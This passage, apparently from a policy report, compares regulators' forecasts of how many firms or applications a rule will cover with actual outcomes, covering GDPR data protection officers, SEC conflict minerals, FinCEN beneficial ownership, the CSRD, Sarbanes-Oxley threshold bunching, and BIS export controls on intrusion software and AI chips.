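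Germany accounted for nearly 200,000 of the total. Its national law had required data protection officers before the GDPR, and Fennessy treated Germany separately because its standard differed. IAPP (2019) extrapolated the German figure from data that the German states supplied, so even that number is partly an estimate.

About a quarter of the 500,000 is extrapolated. The 12 countries produced about 80% of the area's GDP, of which Germany produced roughly a quarter. Scaling up by GDP from the 11 countries other than Germany would add about 60,000 registrations instead of 124,000, for a total near 435,000. Either total is far above the forecasts, and Fennessy conceded that IAPP's estimate had fallen "far short of the reality".

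However, the forecasts counted people, while the 2019 figure counts organisations. The law lets several organisations share one officer, who may be an outside consultant. In France, 51,866 organisations had registered by April 2019, with 17,905 officers between them, or 2.9 organisations per officer. In Ireland, 1,185 organisations had just over 900 officers, or about 1.3 organisations per officer. Nobody published a ratio for all of Europe, so the table uses both the French and Irish ratios.

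| Comparison | Forecast | Outcome | Accuracy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers worldwide against organisations in Europe | 75,000 | 500,000 | 6.7 |
| Organisations in Europe | about 38,600 | 500,000 | 13 |
| Officers in Europe, if sharing was as common as in Ireland | about 23,500 | about 380,000 | 16 |
| Officers in Europe, if sharing was as common as in France | about 23,500 | about 173,000 | 7 |

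Comparing numbers of organisations is cleanest because it requires no guess about how many shared a data protection officer after 2018. IAPP assumed one officer for each private firm and one for every five public agencies, so its forecast implied 19,551 firms and 19,000 agencies.

The top row shows the comparison IAPP made in 2019, which mixes both territories and units. Its ratio is close to the French-adjusted one only by accident, because two errors roughly cancel. The forecast covered the whole world, which made it about three times too large for the comparison, and the outcome counted organisations instead of officers, which made it about three times too large as well.

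German law explains part of the error, because IAPP had modelled only the EU rule. If Germany made up a fifth of IAPP's European forecast, roughly its share of the economy, the forecast for the rest of Europe was about 31,000 organisations. The actual number there was about 300,000, which would still be about ten times the forecast.

### Where the missing organisations were

Public bodies should have been easy to count, because the trigger for them needs almost no interpretation and governments know which public bodies they have. IAPP nevertheless estimated their number by dividing 19 million public employees by 1,000, the average size of a large private enterprise, which gave 19,000 agencies for the whole EU. Fennessy reports that 16,000 public bodies had registered in France alone by April 2019. Article 37 has no minimum size for public bodies, so even a village council with four employees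 needs a data protection officer.

Most of the rest were small private organisations. About 300,000 organisations had registered outside Germany. Public bodies made up 18% of registrations in Ireland, 31% in France and 35% in Italy, so even at the Italian rate about 195,000 of the 300,000 were private. The EU, including Germany, had only about 53,000 firms with 250 to 2,999 employees, and relatively few larger ones. At least two-thirds of the private registrations must therefore have come from organisations of the size IAPP had left out.

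The count also depended on the date. French registrations rose 31% in less than four months, from 39,500 at the end of 2018 to 51,866 in mid-April 2019. In Austria, registrations slowed sooner, with 4,754 in 2018 and only 353 in the first months of 2019.

Registrations varied widely between countries under the same article. Austria had more than four times as many as Ireland but less than twice the population. Fennessy found that Austria's registrations per company almost exactly matched the European average when Germany was excluded. Irish organisations may have read the trigger more narrowly, or more of them may have ignored it, but the totals can't show which.

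### Advice to appoint one in doubtful cases

After both forecasts, the Article 29 Working Party recommended that most organisations err on the side of appointing an officer, even if the law did not strictly require one. The Working Party was the group of national data protection authorities that interpreted the law at the time, so its advice gave firms a reason to register. IAPP reported this advice in a guide to training officers, but repeated the forecast of 75,000 unchanged.

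The advice made precautionary filings more likely. An organisation that was unsure about "large scale" could pay a lawyer for an opinion that a regulator might later reject, or it could avoid that risk by appointing a data protection officer. An appointment could be cheap, although REACH pre-registration had been free. IAPP estimated that basic training would take about three days and cost about €1,500. In a survey that Pfeifle and Heimes described, about 90% of companies planned to give the job to their existing privacy chief or another current employee. Small organisations could also share a consultant.

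The same survey suggested that the forecast was too low, because it counted only organisations legally obliged to appoint an officer and many others would appoint one anyway. Eighty per cent of respondents said they would appoint an officer, which Pfeifle and Heimes described as erring on the side of caution. The respondents were IAPP members and newsletter readers, so the 80% could not be applied to businesses in general.

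Nobody knows how many of the 500,000 were precautionary. When people asked IAPP soon afterwards how many organisations ought to have registered, Fennessy replied that IAPP could not yet answer. Some organisations had also not registered when they should have. The Irish regulator had checked its notifications from public bodies and planned to remind those that had not registered. It intended to do the same for private firms, which is much harder because somebody has to apply Article 37 to each firm to determine whether it had to register.

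### The Commission's abandoned headcount

The Commission's 2012 proposal had a trigger that made the affected firms easier to count. It would have required a data protection officer in every enterprise with 250 or more employees, in public bodies, and in firms of any size whose core activities involved regular and systematic monitoring. The Commission examined the effects of this requirement, and of a new duty to assess privacy risks, in an annex to its impact assessment. After a review by the Commission's Impact Assessment Board, staff added detail on the consequences for small firms.

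The cost and coverage estimates in that assessment were for the 2012 trigger. During the negotiations, Parliament and the Council dropped the headcount and made the duty depend on what a firm does with data. Comparing the estimates with the 500,000 would therefore not give a valid accuracy ratio, since even a perfect forecast for the old rule could have looked far too low in 2019.

Officials could have looked up most of the private-sector count for the headcount trigger, because Eurostat already published the number of firms with 250 or more employees. On the Commission's later figures, that trigger would have caught somewhat more than 53,000 firms. That is about a quarter of the private organisations that had registered outside Germany by 2019, even though the 53,000 includes German firms. IAPP was forecasting for the final text, but by starting from large firms it in effect used the population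 that the abandoned text would have covered.

### An exemption that exempted few

The GDPR did keep a headcount threshold in Article 30, which requires organisations to record in writing what personal data they process, why, and who receives it. Article 30(5) exempts organisations with fewer than 250 employees. Small and medium-sized firms make up 99% of EU companies, so on headcount alone the exemption would cover almost every company.

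But the exemption does not cover processing that is likely to put people's rights at risk, is more than occasional, or includes sensitive data. Almost any employer does at least one of these kinds of processing. A bakery with six employees, for example, processes their pay data every month, which is more than occasional, and may keep their sick notes, which contain sensitive health data.

The 2012 draft would have exempted the bakery. The German think tank cep explained that the draft exempted firms with fewer than 250 employees if they processed data only as an activity "ancillary" to their main business. The final law kept the 250-employee threshold but attached different conditions to it, which greatly changed the number of exempt firms.

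In May 2025 the Commission proposed widening the exemption as part of Omnibus IV, a package of amendments meant to reduce paperwork. The limit would rise to 750 employees, and an organisation would lose the exemption only for processing likely to cause a "high risk", according to the EDPB, the board of national data protection authorities that replaced the Working Party. Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU law, reports that the Commission estimated nearly 38,000 companies would benefit from the whole package.

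The 38,000 is the number of "small mid-caps", a new category of companies that are too large to count as small or medium-sized firms but are still below certain limits on staff and finances. It is a poor estimate of how many organisations would gain from the record-keeping change. The law firm Taylor Wessing noted that the data protection authorities had asked why the exemption covered all organisations with fewer than 750 employees and not just the defined categories. More importantly, the 38,000 leaves out firms with fewer than 250 employees, which were already below the old limit but mostly failed the exemption's other conditions. EM Law (2025), another law firm, reported that the authorities expected the change from "risk" to "high risk" to matter more than the higher headcount limit. The EU has more than 20 million small and medium-sized firms, so if only one in twenty gained the exemption,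 that would be more than a million firms.

AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, which opposed the change, warned that the exemption would reach about 99% of EU companies. This estimate errs in the opposite direction by counting every firm under the headcount limit. Nearly all of those firms were under the old limit too, and some will still not qualify because their processing is high-risk. AK Europa also cites the projected saving of €66 million. That is about €1,700 each for 38,000 companies, a believable cost for keeping a register, but only about €3 each for 20 million. The Commission therefore probably based the saving on the newly eligible larger firms and left out most of the small ones.

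Negotiators for Parliament and the Council raised the limit again in June 2026, to fewer than 1,000 employees, and widened the small mid-cap category. *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (2026), an article on the Czech news site První zprávy, pointed out that the figure of 38,000 may therefore be too low. By the European Commission's figures, the EU has about 49,000 firms with 250 to 1,499 employees, so the higher limits can add at most about 11,000.

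The text that the Council of the European Union published also ties the exemption to Article 37. A firm with fewer than 1,000 employees must still keep records of any high-risk processing and of any core activity that requires a data protection officer. A forecast of how many firms the exemption will fully relieve now also depends on how firms will interpret "core activities" and "large scale".

Press coverage concentrated on the headcount. Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD : le registre allégé* (2026) announced a lighter register for companies with fewer than 1,000 employees. Roccia, in *A view from Brussels*, an opinion piece for IAPP, expected the change to achieve "barely anything". Firms will still have to work out whether their processing is high risk, and many will keep records anyway because they need to know what data they hold. This is compatible with the authorities' view that the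 new risk test matters more than the headcount, because they were discussing how many firms would be legally exempt, while Roccia was asking how many would behave differently.

Parliament adopted the package in late November 2026, but it will take effect only after the Council formally adopts it, according to the European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026). The Commission must then report within five years on how far the changes have reduced paperwork. Counting the firms that used the exemption will be difficult because a firm that stops keeping records does not have to tell anyone.

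## Financial reporting rules: counting firms from incomplete registers

Financial regulators often start with better lists than the GDPR's forecasters had. Companies whose shares trade in the United States already file annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and forming an American corporation requires filing a document with a state or tribal office. But officials can only count the companies a new rule will cover from a list alone if it records the fact that brings a company under the rule. Otherwise they have to use something the list does record, such as the company's industry, which may not identify the same companies.

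### An industry code in place of an ingredient

In 2010 Congress ordered the SEC to make companies disclose their use of tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, known as "conflict minerals" because their trade was helping to finance armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A company that reports to the SEC must file a yearly disclosure on Form SD if one of these minerals is "necessary to the functionality or production" of something it makes or contracts others to make. If it has reason to think the minerals may come from Congo or a neighbouring country, it must investigate their source and may have to add a longer Conflict Minerals Report.

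The SEC knew each company's industry code but not what its products contained. When the SEC (2010) proposed the rule, its staff chose the codes of the industries most likely to use the minerals and counted every company with those codes.

| Annual report | Filed each year | Companies the SEC expected to affect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 10-K (mostly US companies) | 13,545 | 5,551 | 41% |
| Form 20-F (foreign companies) | 942 | 377 | 40% |
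| Form 40-F (Canadian companies) | 205 | 66 | 32% |
| Total | 14,692 | 5,994 | 41% |

The total is an exact count only of the companies that had the chosen codes. Under a furniture code, for example, staff would have counted firms that make plain wooden tables along with firms that make beds with electric motors.

The SEC then narrowed the rule but kept its estimate of 5,994 companies. The proposal would have covered a company with "any" influence over how a supplier made a product. The final rule of August 2012 made coverage depend on how much influence the company had over the materials and parts. The SEC also dropped minerals that are used to make a product but don't end up in it, and acknowledged that this might reduce the number of companies covered.

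After commenters challenged the cost per company, the SEC raised its estimate of what companies would pay outside professionals from about $71 million a year to about $1.18 billion, a factor of 17. But the two commenters whose cost models it relied on most, the National Association of Manufacturers and a group at Tulane University, had both accepted its count of 5,994 companies. This fits the earlier suspicion that public comments correct unit costs much better than they correct counts.

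### A fifth of the forecast

GAO's *SEC Conflict Minerals Rule* (2015) reports that 1,321 companies filed in the first year. Filings then fell for years. GAO counted 1,230 in 2016, and its *Conflict Minerals* (2024) reports that filings rose in 2023 for the first time since 2014. The figures for 2018 to 2020 are GAO's, as reported by Supply Chain Connect's *Conflict Minerals Reporting Remains Steady*, and the 2022 figure comes from Mondaq's *GAO Reports on Conflict Minerals Compliance in 2022*.

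| Year | Companies that filed | Accuracy ratio against 5,994 |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,321 | 0.22 |
| 2016 | 1,230 | 0.21 |
| 2018 | 1,117 | 0.19 |
| 2019 | 1,083 | 0.18 |
| 2020 | 1,057 | 0.18 |
| 2022 | 1,005 | 0.17 |
| 2023 | 1,017 | 0.17 |

An SEC official told GAO that the estimate was "intentionally overly inclusive" and was meant to satisfy the Paperwork Reduction Act, not to state an expectation. That would be a reasonable defence if the number had appeared only on a paperwork form, but the SEC also used the 5,994 in its economic analysis. It multiplied the count by $250,000 per company for computer systems and by other unit costs to reach an initial cost of $3 billion to $4 billion. In the version based on the manufacturers' model, companies that would have to file bore about $2.7 billion of the cost. With 1,321 companies and the same unit costs, that portion would have been about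 $600 million. The true figure was probably somewhat higher, since some companies must have spent money finding out that they did not have to file.

Some of the shortfall may come from companies that are required to file but don't. *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* reports that industry sources told GAO companies may not be filing because they think the SEC is unlikely to penalize them. SEC officials instead attributed the decline since 2014 to mergers and changes in business practices, according to Mondaq. GAO's yearly samples can't resolve this disagreement because they were drawn from companies that had filed.

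Still, non-compliance is unlikely to explain most of the error. If 5,994 companies had a duty to file, more than three-quarters of them would have had to ignore it in the first year, although they were already sending annual reports to the same regulator. Many companies under the chosen codes probably had no product that met the trigger. Weak enforcement more plausibly explains part of the later decline of 316 companies between 2014 and 2022. The rule remains in force, and *Conflict Minerals* (2026), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, quotes a law firm's advice that it had not changed in the past year.

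The SEC also had to forecast how many companies would need the longer Conflict Minerals Report. In 2010 it assumed 20%, or 1,199 companies, because Congo produced 15% to 20% of the world's tantalum and a smaller share of the other three minerals. The SEC was treating a share of world supply as a share of companies. A manufacturer with a thousand suppliers can easily have a little Congolese tin in its products, and the duty could also fall on companies unable to rule it out. In the final rule the SEC raised the share to 75%, or 4,496 companies, following the manufacturers and the Tulane group.

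The share of companies the SEC assumed in 2012 would need the longer report was about right. In GAO's sample of the 2014 filings, 67% of companies could not determine where their minerals came from, and another 4% reported that they came from Congo or its neighbours. If all such companies needed the longer report, about 940 did, which is 21% of the 2012 forecast and 78% of the 2010 one. The 2010 forecast was closer because it assumed far too many companies and far too small a share, and these errors partly offset each other. In 2012 the SEC corrected only the share, which made the forecast less accurate.

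### Beneficial ownership: a deadline that never arrived

A beneficial owner is a person who ultimately owns or controls a company, whoever's name is on the paperwork. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required small American companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, so that investigators could see who was behind shell companies. FinCEN forecast that roughly 32 million companies would have to report, according to *FinCEN Guts Corporate Transparency Act* by the law firm Wiley Rein.

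State registers show that a company exists, which is most of what the law required for a company to be covered, but they generally lack the information needed to apply the law's 23 exemptions. One exemption was for companies with more than 20 full-time employees in the United States, more than $5 million in yearly receipts and an American office. A clerk who registers a new company doesn't know how many people it will employ, so FinCEN had to estimate how many companies were exempt. Because the exemptions mostly removed larger or already regulated businesses, the forecast consisted largely of small firms, many of which had never dealt with FinCEN.

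The reporting rule took effect on 1 January 2024, and existing companies had until 1 January 2025 to file. On 3 December 2024 a federal court in Texas blocked enforcement nationwide. The Supreme Court put that order on hold in January, but a second Texas order kept the deadline suspended until 18 February. FinCEN then gave most companies until 21 March. On 2 March the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the law against US citizens or domestic companies. Later that month, FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) exempted domestic companies altogether.

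FinCEN did not say how many reports it had received, but it estimated from 2024 data that companies had already incurred about 40% of the expected first-year costs. If costs were proportional to filings, about 13 million companies had reported. This figure is rough, because FinCEN expected a company with a complicated ownership structure to spend up to about 30 times as much on its report as one with a simple structure.

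The 13 million filings were about 0.4 of the 32 million forecast, but this ratio does not measure the forecast's accuracy. A court suspended the deadline with four weeks to go, and many firms file at the last moment, as they did with REACH pre-registration. The forecast could have been accurate or millions too high.

Most of the roughly 19 million missing companies were not breaking the law, because their deadline had not passed. But companies formed in 2024 had 90 days to report, and for those formed before early September, that period ended before the court intervened. Comparing their reports with state registrations for the same months, after removing exempt companies, would give a real compliance rate.

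The rule change had by far the largest effect on the count. Wiley Rein describes a fall from roughly 32 million companies to just under 12,000, but the two figures aren't comparable. The 32 million was a first-year total. For the new figure, FinCEN expected 25,000 first reports in the first year and 5,000 in each of the next two, which averages 11,667 a year. The new figure also leaves out foreign companies that had already filed in 2024, so it forecasts future filers rather than all the companies the rule covers.

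| Count | Companies |
|---|---|
| Original forecast for the first year | about 32 million |
| Reports filed in 2024, inferred from costs | about 13 million |
| First reports expected in the first year after the change | 25,000 |
| Average over three years after the change | 11,667 |

Even the figure of 25,000 is doubtful. It includes 20,000 existing foreign companies that had not yet filed, which FinCEN described as about 0.6% of the original population. But 0.6% of 32 million is about 190,000, and 20,000 is 0.06%, so either the count or the percentage is wrong by a factor of ten. FinCEN's burden hours are consistent with the 20,000, which suggests that the percentage is wrong, but they would also be consistent if staff had used a wrong count throughout the calculation. Elsewhere in the same analysis, FinCEN puts the yearly cost of first reports from the second year on at $22.1 million, although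 the top of its own range is $12.9 million.

### EU sustainability reporting: a forecast nobody can check

In 2021 the European Commission proposed what became the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), which requires companies to report on environmental and social matters. The Commission expected the number of companies required to report to rise from about 11,700 to about 49,000. The directive would cover all large companies and all listed companies except the very smallest. A company counted as large if it exceeded two of three limits: 250 employees, €40 million in turnover and €20 million in assets.

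Forecasters therefore could not rely on headcount statistics alone. A commodity trader with 60 employees could qualify on turnover and assets, while a cleaning company with 400 might not qualify. Forecasters needed each company's headcount, turnover and assets, which are in annual accounts held by separate national registries. A parent company can often report on behalf of its subsidiaries, so the 49,000 companies would have produced fewer than 49,000 reports.

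The starting figure of 11,700 was itself an estimate, from a 2020 study for the Commission by CEPS, a Brussels think tank. When the EU adopted the previous directive in 2014, the Commission expected it to cover about 6,000 companies. CEPS found that only about 2,000 met the directive's minimum terms, but that the total was about 11,700 with the companies that national governments had added. Some governments had, for instance, set the limit at 250 employees instead of 500. The accuracy ratio is about 0.3 under the directive's minimum terms and about 2 under the national laws that companies actually faced.

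Politicians cut the scope of the new directive before most of the 49,000 companies had reported. The Council adopted the final text on 24 February 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Omnibus I CSRD and CS3D simplification* (2026). A company now has to report only if it has more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. Small and medium-sized listed companies are no longer covered, according to EY's *EU adopts major reforms to streamline CSRD sustainability reporting*.

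Estimates of how many companies remain covered differ by a factor of two. The consultancy Nexio Projects' *Omnibus I is finalised* (2026) puts the reduction at roughly 80%, while BPMA's *EU Gives Final Approval For CSRD and CSDDD Simplification* (2026) puts it at about 90%. From a starting total of 49,000, the first would leave about 9,800 companies and the second about 4,900.

The 90% is more likely to be right. The Commission used 80% in February 2025 for its own proposal, which combined the limit of 1,000 employees with much lower financial limits. Parliament and the Council then added the €450 million turnover test, which can only have further reduced the number of firms covered. The 80% is probably left over from the earlier version, much as the SEC's figure of 5,994 was kept after the conflict minerals rule was narrowed. Any error in the 49,000 also affects both percentages.

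That error will stay unknown, because the companies whose reports would have tested the forecast no longer have to report. According to Nexio Projects, large companies that the 2014 directive did not cover are due to publish their first reports in 2028, on the 2027 financial year, so the new estimate can be checked from then. Governments have until 19 March 2027 to write the changes into national law, a step that increased the number of companies covered almost sixfold in the previous round.

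Companies based outside the EU are harder to count. The rule covers them if the group has more than €450 million in turnover within the EU and its EU subsidiary or branch has more than €200 million. Forecasters cannot apply this test to a group that publishes only a single sales figure for "Europe, the Middle East and Africa".

### Firms that stay below the line

All of these forecasts assume that companies will not change size in response to the rule. But a threshold gives companies just above it a reason to shrink and those just below it a reason not to grow, so firms cluster just under it, a pattern called bunching. A count based on last year's accounts will miss this, because companies had no reason to avoid the threshold that year.

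The best-known example in financial reporting is section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It requires managers to assess their company's internal controls (the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of its accounts) and an outside auditor to check the assessment. The SEC applied these requirements from late 2004 to companies with a public float of at least $75 million. It repeatedly postponed them for smaller companies, which Congress permanently exempted from the auditor's check in 2010.

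Public float is the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. A company measures it once a year, at the end of its second financial quarter. Managers can lower it by buying back shares, paying out cash, or arranging for insiders to own more of the company. They can also release bad news before the measurement date so that the share price falls.

*Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) looked for these tactics by comparing companies below the threshold with control firms. The small companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders, reduced the number of shares held by outsiders, disclosed more bad news and reported lower earnings. This combination is fairly good evidence that some were staying small on purpose, because bad business could explain the low investment and poor earnings but would less easily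 explain why struggling companies paid out more cash and moved shares away from outsiders.

Bunching also complicates research on what a rule costs. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared companies on either side of the $75 million line. Companies that had manoeuvred below it might differ from the rest, so Iliev used each company's float from 2002, before companies knew where the line would be. The rule led companies to report earnings more cautiously, but it imposed real costs and on balance reduced the market value of small companies, which gave their managers a good reason to avoid it.

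How much bunching distorts a scope estimate depends on how many of the expected companies are near the threshold. If the forecast is otherwise perfect:

accuracy ratio = 1 − (share of expected companies near the threshold × share of those that stay below it)

Suppose an agency expects 4,000 companies to exceed $75 million, of which 100 are below $80 million. If half of those 100 find a way to stay under the threshold, 3,950 remain, and the ratio of actual to expected companies is 0.99. If the agency had expected only 120 companies, including the same 100 near the threshold, 70 would remain and the ratio would be 0.58. Bunching below a threshold can therefore distort a forecast much more when the rule covers a few companies clustered near the threshold than when it covers thousands of companies of all sizes.

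A researcher can look for bunching by counting companies in narrow bands, such as every $1 million of float. Without bunching, the counts should change smoothly from one band to the next. An excess just below the threshold and a gap just above it suggest that companies have moved. This works less well for companies that anticipate the threshold and stop growing early, for example at $60 million, because they are spread over many bands. Gao and colleagues' approach can pick up some of these companies because it looked at what companies did as well as their final size.

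The new EU thresholds also leave room for bunching. A company escapes the reporting duty if it stays under either limit, so one with €600 million in turnover and 1,020 employees could get under the employee limit by outsourcing its canteen or call centre. The outsourcing would have to last for much of the year, because the directive uses average headcount over the financial year, as LexBlog notes, whereas an American company only has to keep its float down on one day. Turnover is harder to reduce, since a company would have to turn away customers or split in two. This difficulty also matters for the revenue tests in some AI laws.

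## Export controls: forecasting licences when the rule covers items and ownership

Under an export control, a company needs a government licence to send certain items to certain buyers abroad. Export controls apply to transactions, whereas the financial rules applied to companies, so officials usually forecast the number of licence applications and seldom count the firms involved. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, makes these forecasts for most commercial items. Nobody outside the government can calculate an accuracy ratio for any of the rules below, because either the licensing records are confidential or BIS dropped or suspended the rule before it could produce a year of applications.

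### When a sale needs a licence

Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the end user (who will receive it) and the end use (what they will do with it). Under BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021), for example, an American company can generally sell a tool for testing a network's defences to a bank in China without a licence. It needs a licence to sell the same tool to a Chinese ministry, or to the bank if it knows the bank will use the tool to break into somebody else's network.

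BIS forecasts the number of licence applications to satisfy the Paperwork Reduction Act. It does not have to count small entities under the Regulatory Flexibility Act, because that duty applies only to rules that require public notice, and export controls are exempt. The paperwork forecast is therefore often the only official estimate of a rule's scope.

That figure can be far from the number of sales a rule affects:

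applications = (controlled sales × share outside any exception × share that exporters still pursue ÷ sales per licence) + precautionary applications

A licence exception lets an exporter ship a controlled item without applying if the sale meets certain conditions. Exporters also abandon some sales because they expect a refusal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations it considers a security or foreign policy risk, and says it generally applies "a presumption of denial" to applications to supply them (BIS, 2025). One licence can also authorise many shipments.

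In an invented example, American firms plan 10,000 controlled sales a year and exceptions cover 90% of them, which leaves 1,000 that need a licence. Exporters abandon 600 of those, and each licence covers four of the remaining 400, so BIS receives 100 applications. If BIS became stricter and exporters gave up on another 200 sales, applications would fall to 50 even though the rule was blocking more trade.

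An exporter can also do a lot of work without ever applying for a licence. It has to find out who the customer is and whether an exception applies before it knows whether it needs one.

Outsiders can't easily check the forecasts. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 generally keeps information from licence applications confidential, and BIS's public totals do not show which rule required each application.

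### Intrusion software: a proposal with no forecast

In December 2013 the 41 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinate their controls on arms and on civilian goods with military uses, agreed to control products that create, deliver or communicate with "intrusion software". Such software gets past a computer's defences to extract data or change what the computer does.

*Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (May 2015) was BIS's proposed rule for applying the agreement. Companies would have needed a licence to export the controlled items anywhere except Canada, and almost the only exemptions would have been for some exports to or for the US government. The controls would have covered the tools that security firms use to test their clients' networks, as well as proprietary research on software flaws and how to exploit them.

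BIS had an estimate of 58 minutes per application, but the proposal did not forecast how many applications companies would file. BIS wrote that the impact was "unknown to BIS" and asked companies how many more applications they would file each year. It also asked how many of these would be for products that exceptions then covered, and how many would be for "deemed" exports, such as sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague inside the United States.

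BIS believed that existing encryption controls already covered most of the products. However, most encryption products qualified for a licence exception, which the proposal would have removed for intrusion tools. A company that had been filing no licence applications could therefore have had to file one for each foreign customer, even if it sold only products that BIS already controlled. BIS planned to limit the effect by issuing broad licences for certain types of buyers and destinations.

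BIS received almost 300 comments. Many argued that the rule's wording covered more than intended, put a heavy licensing burden on legitimate security work and could cripple research. On this reading, a researcher who found a flaw in a German company's software might have needed a licence to send that company the technical details. BIS's later summaries of the comments don't give a total for the licence applications that companies expected to file, so any security industry forecast based on their answers is not public.

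The United States returned to Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017 and negotiated a narrower text instead of revising its proposal. The new text focused on "command and control" tools and excluded basic software updates and technical information exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. The comments therefore greatly reduced the rule's scope but did not produce a numerical estimate of it.

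### The narrower rule and its forecast of 170

BIS adopted the narrower controls in October 2021, together with a new licence exception for most destinations. This time it forecast 170 applications a year.

| | Shipments a year | No application needed | Application needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product categories already on the control list | 980 | 860 | 120 |
| New product categories | about 1,060 | 1,010 | 50 |
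| Total | about 2,040 | 1,870 | 170 |

By BIS's figures, exporters would file no application for more than nine in ten of these shipments. BIS added no paperwork burden for them, because the exception does not require exporters to submit anything. The exporter still has to check that it qualifies, which can include finding out whether a foreign researcher works for a government.

The 120 came from 2020 customs records, which showed how many shipments in the existing categories had gone to countries where the exception would not normally apply. BIS had no such records for the new categories, so it started with the $55.7 billion of telecom, computer and information technology services exports in 2019. It multiplied this by 12.1%, the share of all American exports subject to a licence requirement. It then divided the result by $40,000, the average value of a shipment in the existing categories,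 to get about 168,000 shipments, and assumed that 0.03% of these would need an application.

BIS gave no source for the 0.03%, which determines its forecast of 50 applications from the new categories. At 0.3%, the forecast would be about 500. BIS also assumed that less than 5% of shipments in the new categories would need a licence, although about 12% did in the existing categories. At the existing categories' rate, the new ones would produce about 130 applications, bringing the total to 250.

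Other errors could go in either direction. Exporters generally do not have to report internet deliveries of software in the customs system, so the 980 probably omits many sales of a downloadable product. But BIS counted one application per shipment, although one licence could cover several.

In its final rule of May 2022, BIS added a long list of organisations to its definition of a "government end user" and corrected wording that had made the exception too broad. It kept its forecast of 170, as the SEC kept its estimate of 5,994 companies after narrowing the conflict minerals rule. BIS also misprinted the starting figure as $55,657,000, a thousandth of the true amount, but used the correct figure in the later steps.

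BIS had received only 12 comments on the 2021 version. One commenter called the estimated yearly cost of $2,520 a gross underestimate. It does look very low, because it covers only the half hour each applicant spends on the form. BIS replied that no commenter had supplied data or another estimate, and that it had consulted its advisory committees, which include industry members. Nobody appears to have challenged the estimate of 170.

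The rule has applied since March 2022, so the number of applications exists but is not public. BIS could easily check at least part of its forecast, because applicants must give each product's classification and the new categories have their own classifications.

### Advanced chips and the AI Diffusion rule

In October 2022 BIS restricted exports of advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them, and a year later it revised the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The 2022 controls covered a chip if its performance exceeded technical limits, including one on how fast it could exchange data with other chips.

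A manufacturer can design a product to stay under such a limit, so bunching can occur among products instead of firms. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with data exchange cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The A800 did most of what the A100 did but needed no licence, so a licence forecast based on earlier A100 sales to China would have been too high. In 2023 BIS dropped the limit on data exchange and relied on measures of computing power, which brought the A800 under control. A product line could therefore leave the rule's scope and return to it within a year, while the number of companies selling advanced chips hardly changed.

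The number of applications that followed is not public. Even a published total would be hard to interpret, because applications could fall if exporters gave up on China, redesigned their chips or received broader licences from BIS.

BIS went much further in January 2025 with its AI Diffusion rule. The rule created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, added new licence exceptions and revised the programme for approving data centres in advance, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). It also controlled the weights (the learned numbers in a trained model) of the most advanced closed AI models, using the 10^26 FLOP threshold from BIS's proposed reporting rule for AI developers.

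The number of applications under such a rule depends heavily on its exceptions. If exceptions cover 95% of sales rather than 90%, half as many sales need a licence, although the rule covers the same chips and buyers. Advance approval of a data centre reduces applications further, because one approval can replace many licences.

The rule never got far enough for a forecast to be tested. It formally took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May, according to the text on GovInfo. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports. A researcher who counted from the formal date would find few or no applications over four months and might conclude that BIS had badly overestimated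 the number, even though exporters did not yet have to apply.

BIS also promised a formal notice of the rescission. In November 2025 another law firm, ArentFox Schiff (2025), still worried that the rule might remain in the text of the export regulations and confuse exporters. A count of covered firms based on that text would include companies against which BIS had said it would not enforce the rule.

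### Companies that listed parties own

Until September 2025, anyone could count the parties the Entity List covered by reading it. There were about 3,400, about 1,100 of them Chinese, according to The Sun Malaysia's *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*. A subsidiary that was legally separate from its listed parent was not restricted unless BIS listed it too. BIS worried that listed parties could set up new companies and keep buying through them.

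The Affiliates Rule, published in the Federal Register as *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), extended export restrictions on listed parties to any foreign company in which those parties together own at least 50%, directly or indirectly.

The rule adds together the stakes of listed owners and applies down chains of ownership. In one of BIS's examples, listed companies A and B own 35% and 15% of company C. Together they own 50%, so the rule covers C. If C owns half of company D, the rule covers D as well, although A and B have a combined economic interest of only 25% in it. The rule would also cover a company half-owned by D, in which their interest would be 12.5%.

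To count the covered companies, a forecaster has to start with the list and add every foreign company in which listed parties own at least half. The forecaster then treats the added companies as listed and repeats the search until there are no more to add. This requires shareholder records from every country where such companies might exist. BIS warned that ownership is opaque in some jurisdictions and that accurate data are hard to get.

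BIS published no such count. It forecast filings:

| Part of the rule | Extra filings a year |
|---|---|
| Entity List | 170 applications |
| Certain foreign-made products subject to US rules | 5 applications |
| Military End-User List | 30 applications |
| Certain parties under Treasury sanctions | 55 applications |
| Temporary licence for some sales, first year only | 10 fewer applications |
| Sum of these figures | 250 applications |
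| Total that BIS stated | 245 applications |
| Requests by affiliates for an exclusion | 35 appeals |

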